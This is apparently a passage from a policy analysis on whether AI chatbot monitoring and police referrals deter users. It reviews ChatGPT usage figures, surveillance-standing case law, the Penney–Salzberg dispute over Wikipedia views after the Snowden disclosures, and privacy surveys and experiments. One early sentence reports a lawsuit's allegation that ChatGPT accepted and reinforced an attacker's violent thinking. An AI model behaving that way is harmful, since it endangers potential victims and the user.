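If the arrest report is accurate, the messages named a target, mentioned a new gun and, according to Tech Times UK, described a "last chance", so this was not an innocent question flagged by mistake. A reviewer who read them and did nothing would have repeated the decision Altman apologised for. The woman's remark that she used AI like a "diary" may mean that she never intended to act, but nobody could have known that from the text alone.

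Users who ask about drug doses, divorce or extremist history should infer very little from this case about their own risk. People who use a chatbot to vent violent anger they have no intention of acting on have more reason to take notice, and some may now stop. Whether that is a loss depends partly on whether venting calms people or encourages them, and on whether a chatbot's replies help. The plaintiffs suing over Tumbler Ridge allege that ChatGPT accepted and reinforced the attacker's violent thinking. If that proves true, the venting that monitoring discourages could sometimes be dangerous in itself.

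### Millions of people still ask

More than 40 million people worldwide turn to ChatGPT for health information every day, according to January 2026 figures that OpenAI gave to Axios for *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care*. Health makes up over 5% of all messages. Some of these questions are about routine matters such as a confusing bill, but the 1.6 to 1.9 million weekly questions about health insurance are less than 1% of health questions if each of the 40 million people asks at least one a day. These figures, along with the 1.2 million users a week who show signs of suicidal planning, are hard to reconcile with the idea that monitoring has frightened people in general away from sensitive subjects.

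Use also grew after OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it might report users to the police. Altman put weekly users at 800 million that October, and the company put them at more than 900 million the following February. The angry reaction to the disclosure didn't cause users to leave en masse.

This evidence doesn't rule out deterrence. Suppose that 42 million people a day would ask about their health if they believed no one could ever read the conversation. Monitoring would then have deterred two million people a day from asking, and OpenAI would still have reported 40 million. To measure the loss, researchers need to know what people would have asked without the monitoring or without knowing about it, and a usage total can't show that. The growth figures can't either, because ChatGPT was spreading quickly for other reasons and might have grown even faster without the disclosure.

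Totals also combine people in very different positions. Many of the 40 million may not know about the monitoring, so their openness doesn't show how people who do know behave. A woman who asks about cramps but leaves out a recent abortion still adds to the count. And the worldwide total would hardly change if a small group, such as all the undocumented immigrants in one country, stopped asking ChatGPT about hospital treatment.

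The timing of health conversations further complicates the sceptics' reading. Seven in ten take place outside normal clinic hours, when users have few alternatives. People in that position may ask despite being afraid, so their questions show only that they valued an answer more than they feared the consequences of asking.

Heavy use still makes a very large deterrent effect on ordinary health questions unlikely, at least at the current level of public awareness, and anyone who claims such an effect ought to explain the 40 million figure. But a loss of one or two per cent, or a much bigger loss among a few vulnerable groups, would fit the same figures.

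### Why the courts were unimpressed

Sceptics can also cite two US Supreme Court decisions. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), political activists sued over an Army programme that collected information about civilian protest. The Court held, by five votes to four, that a "subjective 'chill'" could not take the place of a specific present or threatened harm. In the 2013 *Clapper* case, the plaintiffs were lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who feared that the government would intercept their calls and emails to contacts abroad. Some had started travelling to meet those contacts in person. The Court, again by five to four, refused to count the cost of such precautions as an injury because the plaintiffs could not show that interception was certainly impending.

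Both cases were decided on standing, the requirement that a person who sues in federal court must have suffered, or be about to suffer, a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Neither case reached a trial on how surveillance had affected people's behaviour, so neither court found that surveillance had no effect.

In *Clapper*, the trips abroad were an expensive change in behaviour, but they count as displacement because the conversations still took place.

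*Laird* illustrates a problem with judging deterrence by the people who sue. The activists' own lawyer conceded that his clients were not the kind of people who are "cowed and chilled", and argued that they represented millions who were less brave. The Court held this against them. Yet the people surveillance silences most are also the least likely to sue the Army, so courts will tend to see plaintiffs who were barely deterred. Later, in *Wikimedia v. NSA*, Wikipedia's operator tried to address this problem with evidence about readers' behaviour.

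Sceptics can use one idea from the decisions outside a courtroom, which is that when someone says surveillance made them hold back, it is hard for anyone else to check. If people could win damages on their word alone, some would exaggerate, and others would sincerely blame surveillance for silences that had another cause. Researchers face the same difficulty when users tell them they would have asked ChatGPT something if it were private. That is a reason to look for evidence of changed behaviour, and equally for evidence behind OpenAI's statement that its referrals are disrupting plots.

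### Where the two sides part

Supporters of police referral can accept that it makes some lawful users hesitate, and most critics would want a company to tell the police about a credible plan to attack a school. The two sides disagree first about how many people monitoring deters. If 1% of the people who would otherwise ask ChatGPT about their health on a given day give up because of monitoring, around 400,000 people a day go without an answer, including some who would have gone to hospital in time because of it. If monitoring deters one person in 10,000, the figure is about 4,000 a day, many of whom will find what they need elsewhere. Everything OpenAI has published is consistent with either rate. Supporters convinced of the higher rate would have to show that referrals prevent a good deal of violence, while critics convinced of the lower one would have to base more of their objection on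 privacy or on the company's power over its users.

Supporters and critics also disagree about what happens when a company gets it wrong. Supporters think a mistaken referral typically leads to an awkward conversation on the doorstep, a minor harm compared with the chance to prevent another Tumbler Ridge. Critics think of armed officers at the home of someone in a mental health crisis, or of weeks in custody while a lawyer tries to obtain the rest of a transcript. Both can happen, and OpenAI has not said how often either does. Mistakes matter for deterrence as well as justice, because one well-publicised mistake could frighten many more people than it directly harms. Even supporters who care only about preventing violence have a reason to want few mistakes, because frightened users, including some the company most needs to notice, may move to tools that nobody monitors.

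Much of the conflict would disappear if better design could reduce deterrence without letting dangerous people through. The self-harm exception is a modest attempt, because it removes the threat of a police report from a subject on which silence can be deadly. A precise public rule on violence might similarly reassure novelists, defence lawyers and people who are merely angry, because they would know where the line was. But a would-be attacker could read the same rule and leave out whatever it listed, so critics who want a clear line have to explain how it would catch that person. Flexible criteria are harder to evade in this way, but their supporters have to explain how lawful users would know what they can safely say.

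## Did internet users avoid sensitive topics after the 2013 surveillance disclosures?

On 6 June 2013, the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* began reporting on secret documents that Edward Snowden had leaked from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts foreign communications. Readers learned about PRISM, which collected data from large internet companies, and Upstream, which tapped the cables that carry internet traffic. In a Pew survey the following year, 87% of American adults had heard at least a little about the government collecting calls, emails and other online communications. Because most people first learned of the programmes in June 2013, researchers could compare what people looked up before and after they had reason to think someone was watching. ChatGPT's usage totals don't allow this comparison. However, the 2013 disclosures concerned monitoring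 by a government, not a company.

### Google searches

In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, an MIT working paper that became a book chapter in 2017, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker compared Google searches before and after the 2013 disclosures. They drew on a list of keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media, asked independent raters how sensitive the search terms were, and used popular searches as a comparison. Jonathon Penney, who modelled his own study on theirs, reports that searches for sensitive terms fell by about 5% after June 2013. In *Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (2018), written for a lawsuit against the NSA, he puts the fall in the published chapter at 4%.

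The data came from Google Trends, which reports a term's share of all searches on a scale from 0 to 100. A 5% fall therefore means that sensitive terms made up a smaller share of searches, and it can't be converted into a number of people. Some people may also have switched to another search engine rather than avoided the topics.

The result depends on which other variables the analysis includes. Salzberg notes in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019) that when Marthews and Tucker adjust for additional variables in one section of the 2017 version, the drop is smaller and no longer statistically significant. A result is conventionally called significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. The loss of significance makes the figure weak evidence on its own, but the true drop may still not be zero, because a real fall of 4% or 5% is easy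 to miss in noisy data.

Any effect may have been brief. Sören Preibusch studied searches on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and the use of Tor, a browser that hides its users' identity, from May 2013 to January 2014. According to Penney, Preibusch found that people changed their behaviour immediately, but that the changes "faded quickly".

### Forty-eight Wikipedia articles

Penney chose Wikipedia partly because it publishes actual view counts. He took the Homeland Security keywords listed under "terrorism" and found 48 matching articles in English. Some, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", are about violence, but others are about whole countries, including Pakistan and Iran, or broad subjects such as recruitment. The list gave him a set of articles that he hadn't picked himself, and he didn't assume that readers had seen it. The articles drew about 81 million views between January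 2012 and August 2014. A view is counted each time a page loads, so a person who opens an article five times adds five views.

To check that the topics were sensitive, he had 415 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, rate them from 1 to 5. Among other things, they rated how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring online activity. The average was 2.62, slightly below the midpoint, so many of these articles are only mildly sensitive. A chilling effect ought to be stronger for the article on dirty bombs than for the one on Nigeria.

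The 48 articles together averaged 2.78 million views a month before June 2013 and 2.25 million afterwards, a fall of about 19%. Averages can't distinguish a sudden fall from a slide that had already begun, so Penney also used an interrupted time series, which fits one trend before an event and another after it and reads the break between them as the event's effect. The equation is

$$Y = b_0 + b_1 t + b_2 D + b_3 (t - T) D + e.$$

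$Y$ is the articles' total views in month $t$, which runs from 1 (January 2012) to 32 (August 2014). $T$ is 17, the last month before the disclosures. $D$ is 0 up to May 2013 and 1 from June onwards, so the two terms that contain it apply only from June.

The method estimates the remaining values. $b_0$ is the level at the start, and $b_1$ is the number of views gained or lost each month before the disclosures. $b_2$ is the sudden change in the level in June. $b_3$ is the change in slope, so after June the articles gain or lose $b_1 + b_3$ views a month. The error, $e$, is the difference between a month's actual views and the number predicted by the two lines, such as when a war causes a surge of readers.

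Across all 48 articles, views immediately fell by 995,085, or 31% of what the earlier trend predicted for June 2013. The change in the trend's slope was not statistically significant. But views were far higher in November 2012 and July 2014, when Israel and Hamas were fighting in Gaza, than in any other month. The article on Hamas drew 928,533 views in November 2012 and 1,220,490 in July 2014, compared with about 72,000 in an ordinary month.

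Excluding that article reduces the immediate drop to 693,617 views, or 23% of predicted views, and also reveals a change in trend. The other 47 articles had been gaining 41,421 views a month but then began losing 26,092 a month, a slope change of −67,513. (The 2018 declaration mistakenly gives 67,513 as the monthly loss.) Penney took this as evidence of a long-term and possibly permanent chilling effect.

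Excluding the Hamas article was reasonable, because traffic driven by a war in Gaza is unrelated to fear of the NSA. But the lasting decline in views is statistically significant only without that article, and other news also sent readers to the articles that remained. A bombing shortly before the disclosures, for example, could have raised views temporarily and helped produce the decline measured afterward.

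In the 2018 declaration, Penney ran the same equation on all English Wikipedia views from computers, excluding phones, and found a sudden fall of 16% that June. He also tested 25 articles on domestic security, 34 on infrastructure and the 26 most popular articles of the period, and found no significant change in any of the three groups. In the table, an asterisk marks a significant result.

| Views from computers only | Step in June 2013, as a share of predicted views | Change in monthly slope |
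|---|---|---|
| 47 terrorism articles | −23%* | −67,513* |
| The 31 most sensitive of them | −26%* | −41,554* |
| All of English Wikipedia | −16%* | −91 million* |
| 25 security articles | −3% | −20,466 |
| 34 infrastructure articles | −2% | +2,432 |

If the terrorism articles would have lost 16% of their views along with the rest of the site, that leaves about 7 percentage points of their drop to attribute to the chilling effect, or 10 for the most sensitive articles. Penney makes this subtraction himself. He also tried controlling for site-wide traffic in his statistical model, which left much larger drops of 20% and 31%. But he found no correlation between that traffic and the views of either group, so the control probably removed little of the site-wide decline. The subtraction is cruder, but it is a better guide if whatever reduced traffic across the site also affected these articles.

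### When the fall began

The lawsuit was *Wikimedia v. NSA*, filed in 2015 over Upstream by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and eight other organisations. Wikimedia needed evidence of actual harm because the Supreme Court had held in *Clapper* that fear of surveillance was not enough. Penney gave evidence for Wikimedia without pay. The Justice Department hired Alan Salzberg, a statistician who charged \$560 an hour, to examine Penney's work. Penney and Salzberg exchanged two declarations each between December 2018 and March 2019.

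Salzberg (2019), in *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, first objected to the timing of the decline. Views of the 47 articles peaked in April 2013, the month of the Boston Marathon bombing, and were already falling in May, so the June disclosures can't have caused the May decline. Around the time of the bombing, views of the article on jihad more than doubled, and views of "ammonium nitrate", a chemical used in explosives, also rose sharply. When Salzberg moved the break in Penney's equation to April or May, he also found a statistically significant effect.

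A surge in views just before the disclosures tilts the earlier trend line upwards. The line therefore predicts too many views for June, which makes the drop look bigger than it was.

Salzberg also found that the busiest month came before May 2013 for 35 of the 48 articles, in May for two, and later for 11. He took this as evidence against Penney, but it is weaker than it looks, because a lasting drop in June doesn't require a peak in May. If there was such a drop, most articles should have had their busiest month before June. That was true of 37 of the 48, although only 17 of the 32 months came before June.

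Penney made the same point about peaks in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (2019). He had chosen June in advance because the disclosures happened that month, and he argued that searching the data for the best date makes false findings more likely. He added that views had fallen by only about 9% from April to May but 27% from May to July.

He then compared breaks in March, April, May and June by leaving out one month at a time, refitting the equation and checking how well it predicted the missing month. By his count, the version with a June break did better in 46 of 48 tests, and the results held when he removed the articles on jihad and ammonium nitrate.

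In his second declaration, Salzberg replied that there were really only 32 tests. Penney had counted total views and average views separately, but an average is the total divided by the number of articles, so those tests must agree. The sets of articles also overlapped heavily, and leaving out single months works poorly when neighbouring months are similar. More importantly, every version Penney tested had one break and included no other causes, so comparing them can identify the best month for the break but can't show whether the disclosures were responsible.

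Salzberg also found that Penney had replaced the ammonium nitrate article's April figure of 138,363 views with the average of March and May, to show that the article fitted the theory even without its April surge. Statisticians do this to correct errors, but the April figure was accurate.

Penney has the stronger argument about timing, since most of the fall came after May. But interest in the Boston Marathon bombing was fading in the same weeks, and monthly totals can't separate that from any effect of the disclosures. The website that supplied Penney's data also offered daily counts, which could have shown whether views dropped in the days after 6 June or had been falling since late April, but both experts used monthly figures.

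### Adding unlike articles together

Penney added together the views of all the articles in his set, so the most popular articles had the most weight. The four most-read were on Pakistan, Iran, Nigeria and Afghanistan, and Salzberg found that none of them followed the supposed pattern of a steady rise, a sudden drop in June 2013 and a steady decline. Views of the article on Iran, for example, had been falling erratically since January 2012. Salzberg concluded that Penney should never have combined such different articles.

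Penney accused him of cherry-picking because the four countries scored between 1.71 and 1.85 for sensitivity, well below the median of 2.07, so few readers would fear being seen reading about them. Penney pointed instead to the four most sensitive topics: improvised explosive devices, dirty bombs, car bombs and ammonium nitrate. Views of all four rose before June, then dropped and continued to decline. Among the 23 most sensitive articles, median monthly views fell by about 43%, from 12,090 in May to 6,864 in July.

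These figures support him, though the Boston bombing would also have led people to read about explosives. His complaint about the four countries applies equally to his own totals. The 31 most sensitive articles account for only about a third of the views that the trend predicted for June, so about two-thirds of the main result comes from the 16 articles that his raters found least worrying.

Those 16 articles provide a check. The estimates for the two groups add up to the estimate for all 47, so subtraction gives the step for the less sensitive articles, a loss of about 21% of predicted views. The more sensitive articles lost 26%. They lost more, as expected from a chilling effect, but only by about 4 percentage points. Views therefore fell nearly as much for articles that few people would be afraid to open.

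Penney defended adding the articles together as standard practice that reduces noise. Salzberg responded by running the same equation on each article's monthly counts separately. The estimated drop per article was identical but much less certain. Chance alone would now produce a drop that large about 8% of the time. For the 31 most sensitive articles, that probability was just over 5%, while the change in slope remained clearly significant.

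This is less damaging than it seems. Most of the added uncertainty comes from some articles always being far more popular than others. In Salzberg's output, differences between articles account for about 93% of the variation that the equation leaves unexplained. Giving each article its own starting level would remove that variation without changing the estimated drop. Salzberg doesn't defend his version as correct, since it still doesn't account for news or seasonal changes.

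He was also wrong to object that only half the monthly totals fell inside the shaded 95% band on Penney's graph. Such a band normally shows the uncertainty about the trend line, and individual months can often fall outside it.

Salzberg's point about different trends is stronger. If interest in Pakistan peaked in 2012 and interest in ammonium nitrate peaked after the Boston Marathon bombing, the articles' combined views can rise and fall smoothly even though no single article's views did. Salzberg also found that the figures for "recruitment" and "fundamentalism" were identical in 30 of the 32 months, apparently because of a copying error. Correcting it made little difference to the results.

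### Comparison groups and summer holidays

The comparison articles are supposed to show what would have happened to the terrorism articles without the disclosures. Salzberg argued that for this to work, views of all the groups should have followed similar trends beforehand, but they had not. Views of the terrorism articles were rising before June 2013, views of the infrastructure articles were falling, and the other two groups had no significant trend. The popular articles were an especially odd choice because they included "Deaths in 2012", which had about 2 million views a month that year and then quickly lost nearly all of them.

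Penney replied that a perfect match is rarely possible and that textbooks on the method accept a related group that the event shouldn't affect. He reasoned that people who read about terrorism also read about security agencies. The security articles are therefore useful for detecting anything that affected all such readers. But a bombing would not draw readers to an article about bridges or the Department of Homeland Security the way it would to one about car bombs, so comparing against either group can't rule out the Boston bombing as an explanation.

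The security articles may also have changed, although the change wasn't statistically significant. Relative to predicted views, their estimated change in slope was about 2.3% a month, compared with 2.2% for the 47 terrorism articles, but their views varied too much to distinguish such a change from chance. In his 2016 article, Penney also repeated the analysis without the pages on the United Nations and the FBI, which had extreme view counts in some months. The security group then showed a sudden fall of 19% in June, not far from the 26% he found for the most sensitive terrorism articles. Correcting for the similarity of neighbouring months cut the security group's fall to 7% but left the terrorism group's at 25%, so the contrast between the groups depends partly on this correction.

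Another problem was that the period after the disclosures included more summer months, when Salzberg found that views of these articles were significantly lower. June through August made up 3 of the 17 months before the disclosures and 6 of the 15 months after. Penney saw no reason to expect large seasonal effects for terrorism articles. He said that his data covered more than the recommended 12 months both before and after the disclosures, and that the comparison groups would reveal any seasonal pattern.

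Salzberg answered that having enough data to correct for the seasons doesn't mean the analysis corrected for them. Penney's equation contains no seasonal term. Salzberg also quoted Wikimedia's representative, James Alexander, who had testified that English Wikipedia has "a bit of a dip during the summer" because people are out of school. The disclosures came at the start of summer, so the estimated step must include some of that dip.

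Summer can't explain all of the fall in views, though. Penney noted that views from December 2013 to August 2014 stayed lower than in any comparable earlier period, and most of those months are not summer. Subtracting the 16% site-wide fall should also remove an ordinary holiday dip, provided that students make up about the same share of readers for terrorism articles as for the whole site.

### Readers who moved to phones

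To see what happened after 2014, Salzberg collected view counts for the same articles from July 2015 to November 2018. He found that many months had about as many views as the peak months before the disclosures. Penney objected that only the later figures included views on phones. For the Hamas article alone, phones added over 100,000 views in May 2018.

Salzberg accepted the objection and scaled up the earlier figures, a method he called rough. After the adjustment, views in 2015 and 2016 were still at or above their levels in 2012 to 2014. He then applied the same objection to Penney's study. Phones accounted for about 12% of Wikipedia views in January 2012 and 32% by August 2014, so Penney had left out a growing share of readers. Salzberg raised this in the last of the four declarations, so they contain no reply to it.

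Suppose that a group of articles gets 100 views in the first month and 100 in the last. If phones account for 12 views in the first month and 32 in the last, views from computers fall from 88 to 68, a drop of about 23%, although total views have not changed. Penney's main estimate is also 23%, but his was a sudden loss in June, while this one builds up over 31 months.

If readers switched from computers to phones at a steady pace, computers would lose about two-thirds of a view each month, or less than 1% of their total. The switch in June alone could therefore explain hardly any of the step, $b_2$. The shift could distort the slope more, because small monthly losses add up. A steady loss lowers the slope by the same amount before and after June. This makes $b_1$ too low and the later decline, $b_1 + b_3$, look too steep, but it doesn't affect the change in slope, $b_3$. If readers switched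 faster in the later period, $b_3$ would also be too negative, and the equation would show a downturn caused by the switch to phones rather than by fear.

Including views from phones made little difference to the sudden fall in Wikipedia's total views in June 2013, but a large difference to the trend afterwards. Penney's 2016 analysis, which covered both phones and computers, found a sudden fall of 15%, followed by renewed growth of about 114 million views a month, with no significant change in the trend. In the 2018 figures, which covered only computers, the sudden fall was 16%, and growth then turned into a slight decline.

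Views of the terrorism articles still fell faster than views of the site as a whole. After June, computer views of the 47 articles fell by roughly 1.1% a month, compared with Penney's sitewide figure of 0.22%. The difference could reflect a lasting chilling effect or a change in the news.

Salzberg argued that a list of keywords from 2011 would become outdated. It included al-Qaeda but not Islamic State, whose article averaged more than 600,000 views a month from July 2015, more than any of the 48 articles on the list. Penney answered that Salzberg had offered no evidence of declining interest and that adding topics by hand would bias the selection. Choosing topics afterwards does risk bias, but topics on a fixed list drop out of the news and no new ones replace them. That loss would be gradual and would again affect the slope most.

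The later figures don't rule out a lasting effect. Salzberg's graphs have clear peaks around major terrorist attacks in Europe and the United States, so readers may have returned to read about the attacks, and views might otherwise have stayed low. But fear of surveillance may equally have worn off within months, as Preibusch found on Bing.

### What the courts decided and what survives

The trial judge first dismissed the case in October 2015 because Wikimedia had not shown that it had standing to sue. An appeals court revived Wikimedia's claim in 2017, which led to the exchange of declarations. In December 2019, the judge again ruled for the government on standing, and in 2021 the appeals court upheld the result because a trial would have risked exposing state secrets. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2023. The outcome depended on secrecy and on whether Wikimedia could prove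 that the NSA had copied its communications, not on either expert's statistics.

Salzberg's last objection was that even if the disclosures did frighten readers, nothing tied the effect to Upstream, because newspapers had reported on PRISM and British surveillance in the same weeks. Penney conceded that no study of this kind could isolate one programme. This mattered in court because Wikimedia was suing over Upstream and needed that link. Which programme readers had in mind makes little difference to a general account of how people react to being watched.

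The sudden drop still appears after accounting for the criticisms, but it is much smaller than the 30% Penney first reported. Excluding the Hamas article and subtracting the site-wide fall leaves a drop of 7 points, or 10 for the most sensitive articles. The more sensitive articles fell about 4 points further than the less sensitive ones. The fall in Google searches was similar, at 4% to 5%. This agreement makes a small chilling effect more likely than not, though both studies used the same keyword list and the same month, so a problem with either could bias both results. Fading interest in the Boston bombing could also explain part or possibly all of the remaining drop. The claim of a lasting decline is much weaker, because the move to phones and changes in the news would each produce one.

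Penney acknowledges that some of the missing readers may have found the same material elsewhere. The figures also do not apply directly to AI assistants, whose users may know less about being monitored but reveal more about themselves. An AI company with daily records from phones and computers could run the same kind of test on its own users and avoid several of the faults that Salzberg found.

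## What surveys and experiments show about people who know they are watched

Penney and Salzberg could not tell whether Wikipedia's readers had reacted to Edward Snowden's disclosures or to the Boston Marathon bombing. Experiments avoid this problem by choosing at random who sees a reminder of surveillance. The week's news affects both groups equally, so a difference too large for chance must come from the reminder. But most experiments on surveillance, like most surveys of people who use AI assistants, record how people feel or what they say they would do, rather than what they actually do.

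### Reminders of surveillance

Elizabeth Stoycheff, a professor of journalism and new media at Wayne State University, ran one of the best-known early experiments. She built on the spiral of silence, a theory that people are less likely to state a political view when they believe the majority disagrees (Wayne State, *Professor Elizabeth Stoycheff dissects how online government surveillance affects social media*). In *Under Surveillance* (2016), she reminded a random group of her 255 participants that the NSA might be monitoring what they did online. All the participants then saw an invented Facebook post about US air strikes on Islamic State, and said what they thought most Americans believed and how willing they would be to give their own opinion.

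The reminder's effect depended on whether people thought they were in the minority, and those who accepted surveillance as necessary were the most likely to keep a minority view to themselves. This fits Penney's conformity theory better than a fear of punishment, because people who trust the watcher should be the least afraid of it. But the result depends on the combination of the reminder, the perceived majority and the attitude to surveillance, and 255 people is a small sample for testing that. The participants also imagined speaking in front of their Facebook friends, an audience that a chatbot user doesn't have.

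In 2023, Stoycheff tested the effects of commercial monitoring on 540 Americans. She altered a website's privacy policy to mention either cookies, which track visitors, or content moderation. Both made people feel worse, but only the mention of cookies made them less willing to express political views. Adding a national security justification reduced some of the fear but did not make people more willing to express those views.

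An AI company both records what users type and enforces rules about it. If Stoycheff's result applies to chatbots, the record may deter people more than the rules do, and telling users that scanning prevents murders may reassure them without getting them to ask the questions they had been holding back. Whether the result applies is very uncertain, because she measured political expression on a website, not private questions about drugs or debt.

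### Which threats make people careful

In March 2014, nine months after the first Snowden stories, Penney asked 1,212 US internet users to predict how they would react to several hypothetical events (*Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, 2017). These included a vague law against cyberbullying, monitoring by the government, monitoring by an internet company, a legal notice about something they had posted, and a friend's Facebook post about receiving such a notice for illegal downloading. The table shows the share who agreed that they would be more careful, or who said they would be less likely to speak or write about certain topics. A dash means that Penney's text gives no percentage.

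| Imagined event | More careful about what they say | More careful about what they search for | Less likely to speak or write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal notice to the respondent | 81% | 59% or 77% | 75% |
| Government monitoring | 78% | 78% | 62% |
| Legal notice to a friend | 76% | 77% | – |
| Vague cyberbullying law | 69% | – | 39% |
| Monitoring by an internet company | 61% | 65% | – |

The article gives two figures for the effect of a personal notice on searching, 59% in the results and 77% in the discussion. 77% is also the figure for a friend's notice, so Penney may have copied the wrong number, but the article doesn't show which figure is correct.

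These percentages are intentions, and people can become more careful without giving anything up, for example by rereading a comment before posting it. For government monitoring, 78% expected to be more careful about what they said, but only 62% expected to avoid speaking about some topics. Penney reports no figure for avoiding topics in the company's case, so the 61% could include many people who would change only their tone.

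Even 62% is compatible with the modest falls in Wikipedia traffic after 2013. If most readers each gave up one topic out of hundreds, total views would hardly change. People may also overestimate their own caution when a survey has just described a threat to them. Every group in Penney's survey read about a threat before answering, so he could compare the threats with one another but not measure how much any of them changed behaviour.

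A notice addressed to the respondent had the largest effect on speech, and a notice sent to a friend had nearly as large an effect as government monitoring. Penney also found that women and younger people were more likely to be deterred, though the associations were weak. None in the three main scenarios exceeded 0.19 in either direction, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

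### Six weeks of news about data collection

Moritz Büchi and his colleagues in Zurich study "dataveillance", the automated, continuous collection and analysis of people's digital traces by companies and governments. In an earlier Swiss survey of 1,202 internet users, between 20% and 45% said they had held back from various online activities because of it. An experiment published in 2026 suggests a much weaker effect.

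In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, Festic, Büchi and colleagues followed 827 German-speaking Swiss internet users for six weeks in autumn 2023. They preregistered the design, recording their plan publicly before collecting the data. Every three days, participants saw a notification and a news article on a sensitive topic. Each time, there was a 70% chance that both items mentioned data collection; otherwise, neither did. On one occasion, some participants read about new abortion bans in US states, while others read about women deleting period-tracking apps for fear that their data could be used in connection with the bans. The researchers told everyone the study was about online news.

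Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how comfortable they would feel sharing an opinion on the topic online. They could also search for information about it and paste in a link to what they found, or decline to search. Finally, they could answer a personal question, such as whether they had been vaccinated against COVID, or say that they weren't comfortable answering. The last two tasks come closer to measuring behaviour than the rating, which measures an attitude, because participants had to search or disclose something, or refuse.

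All three measures fell after articles about data collection. Comfort with sharing an opinion dropped by 0.17 points, a little under half the gap between men and women (0.36). The odds of searching fell by 13% and the odds of disclosing by 23%. If 60% of people would otherwise have searched, about 57% still would after a 13% fall in the odds.

The researchers estimate that the effect on how comfortable people were sharing opinions ranged from a fall of about 0.50 points to a rise of 0.17, with roughly one person in six becoming slightly more comfortable. Women, older people and people without a degree were less comfortable sharing opinions to begin with, but there was no clear evidence that the articles affected them more.

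It is less certain that feeling watched caused the change. The articles raised participants' agreement with statements such as "My every move is watched online" by only 0.04 points on a five-point scale, about a quarter the size of the fall in comfort. The scale may miss some of the feeling. But the article about period trackers also reports that other women are pulling back, and some readers may have followed their example.

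Festic and colleagues also compared participants with one another. Those who happened to receive more articles about data collection were less likely to search, but not significantly less comfortable sharing opinions or disclosing information. These two results don't confirm the main result, mostly because the comparison was imprecise. Nearly everyone received about 13 such articles out of 19, which left few differences to compare. The margin of error for the opinions estimate includes both zero and an effect several times larger than 0.17.

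Repeated exposure to the articles showed little sign of a cumulative effect. Comfort with sharing opinions rose by about 0.23 points over the six weeks, even though participants continued to receive the articles, but willingness to disclose declined. The order of the topics or growing familiarity with the survey could explain either trend.

The other experiments that Festic and colleagues review had mixed results. Stubenvoll and Binder (2024) taught 500 mostly female Austrian students about online data collection or about ways to protect themselves, and found no significant effect on their behaviour. Students taught about data collection reported less chilling over time. Strycharz and Segijn, with 536 participants in the United States and the Netherlands, found that the effect of advertising surveillance depended on how companies collected the data, and that Americans held back more than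 Dutch participants. A calm explanation of data collection may therefore affect behaviour less than an alarming story about its consequences, which has a small effect.

Saha (2025), in *The Risks of the 'Observer Effect' from Being Watched by AI*, describes a study of people who became aware that researchers were monitoring their social media use. Some posted less, expressed fewer emotions or tried to use more "appropriate" language. These changes in actual behavior resemble the conformity that Penney describes. Saha predicts that chatbot users will react the same way once they believe someone is recording them, but the article is an opinion piece and has no data from chatbots.

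### What users of AI assistants say and do

For *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 Americans who used ChatGPT at least monthly. Of these, 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, more than said the same of the contents of their emails. Yet 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, 35% their finances, 27% their mental health and 13% a legal matter. Because 82% and 47% add up to 129%, at least 29% of the sample must have both called the conversations sensitive and discussed health or wellness.

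Tran and colleagues then tested what makes people uneasy. Each participant read 30 short scenarios in which someone had received their ChatGPT conversations, and rated each from 0 to 100 for how appropriate it was and how much it would concern them. The scenarios randomly varied the recipient, its location, its purpose, the type of conversation, whether the user had consented and whether anyone had removed identifying details.

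Neither the recipient nor the purpose made a detectable difference to how appropriate participants considered sharing conversations. They rated a government agency about the same as a hospital or a big technology company, and "fighting terrorism" about the same as improving the user's experience. These null results are fairly precise. The gap between a government agency and a hospital, for example, was 0.2 points, with a margin of error of about 2 points either way. Secrecy had a slightly larger effect, as sharing conversations without informing the user lowered the rating by about 4 points compared with asking for consent. Leaving in personal details lowered it by 2.

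Participants disliked nearly every scenario, with average ratings of 38 for appropriateness and 67 for concern. They may have objected so strongly to anyone receiving the conversations that the recipient's identity could add little to their objection. The scenarios also left out consequences, such as a visit from the government agency or the company closing the account.

British users also express more caution than they practise. *Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 211 people in the UK. The researchers didn't mention privacy when recruiting, to avoid attracting only people who worry about it. Participants were generally reluctant to share sensitive information, even when it was relevant to a task, but only 7% had opted out of having their conversations used to train AI models. Many also believed that a company could later remove what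 a trained model had learned from them.

Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, in *From Awareness to Practice* (2026), found similar reluctance among 267 US users, whom they recruited through social media, friends and colleagues. Participants were most protective of details such as credit card, social security and phone numbers. Users can withhold a card number and still get a good answer to almost any question. People who are reluctant to "share sensitive information" may therefore still be willing to ask a chatbot anything.

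Health questions are different because the answer often depends on personal details. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports on a representative survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, which found that 34% use chatbots for health. Of those users, 29% would be very or extremely comfortable sharing personal health information with a chatbot, 42% somewhat comfortable, and 26% not too or not at all comfortable. So about 9% of US adults use chatbots for health but are uncomfortable sharing this information with them. Some of them probably ask general questions and leave out their own symptoms. The survey doesn't measure how many do this, or how much worse their answers are.

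These surveys rely on what people report, but two papers from 2026 describe what users did as they typed. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) had ten computer science students do tasks such as drafting emails and searching long documents in a copy of ChatGPT's interface. They planted names, addresses, social security numbers and other personal details in the material and asked the students to treat it as real.

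In the first session, the students used the plain interface, concentrated on the task and showed little concern for privacy. In the second, a panel appeared whenever they tried to send a message containing personal details. It highlighted the details and offered to remove them, make them vaguer or replace them with fake ones. It also had shortcuts to the settings for model training and memory. The students now protected more information, sometimes by hand, and thought about what each task required.

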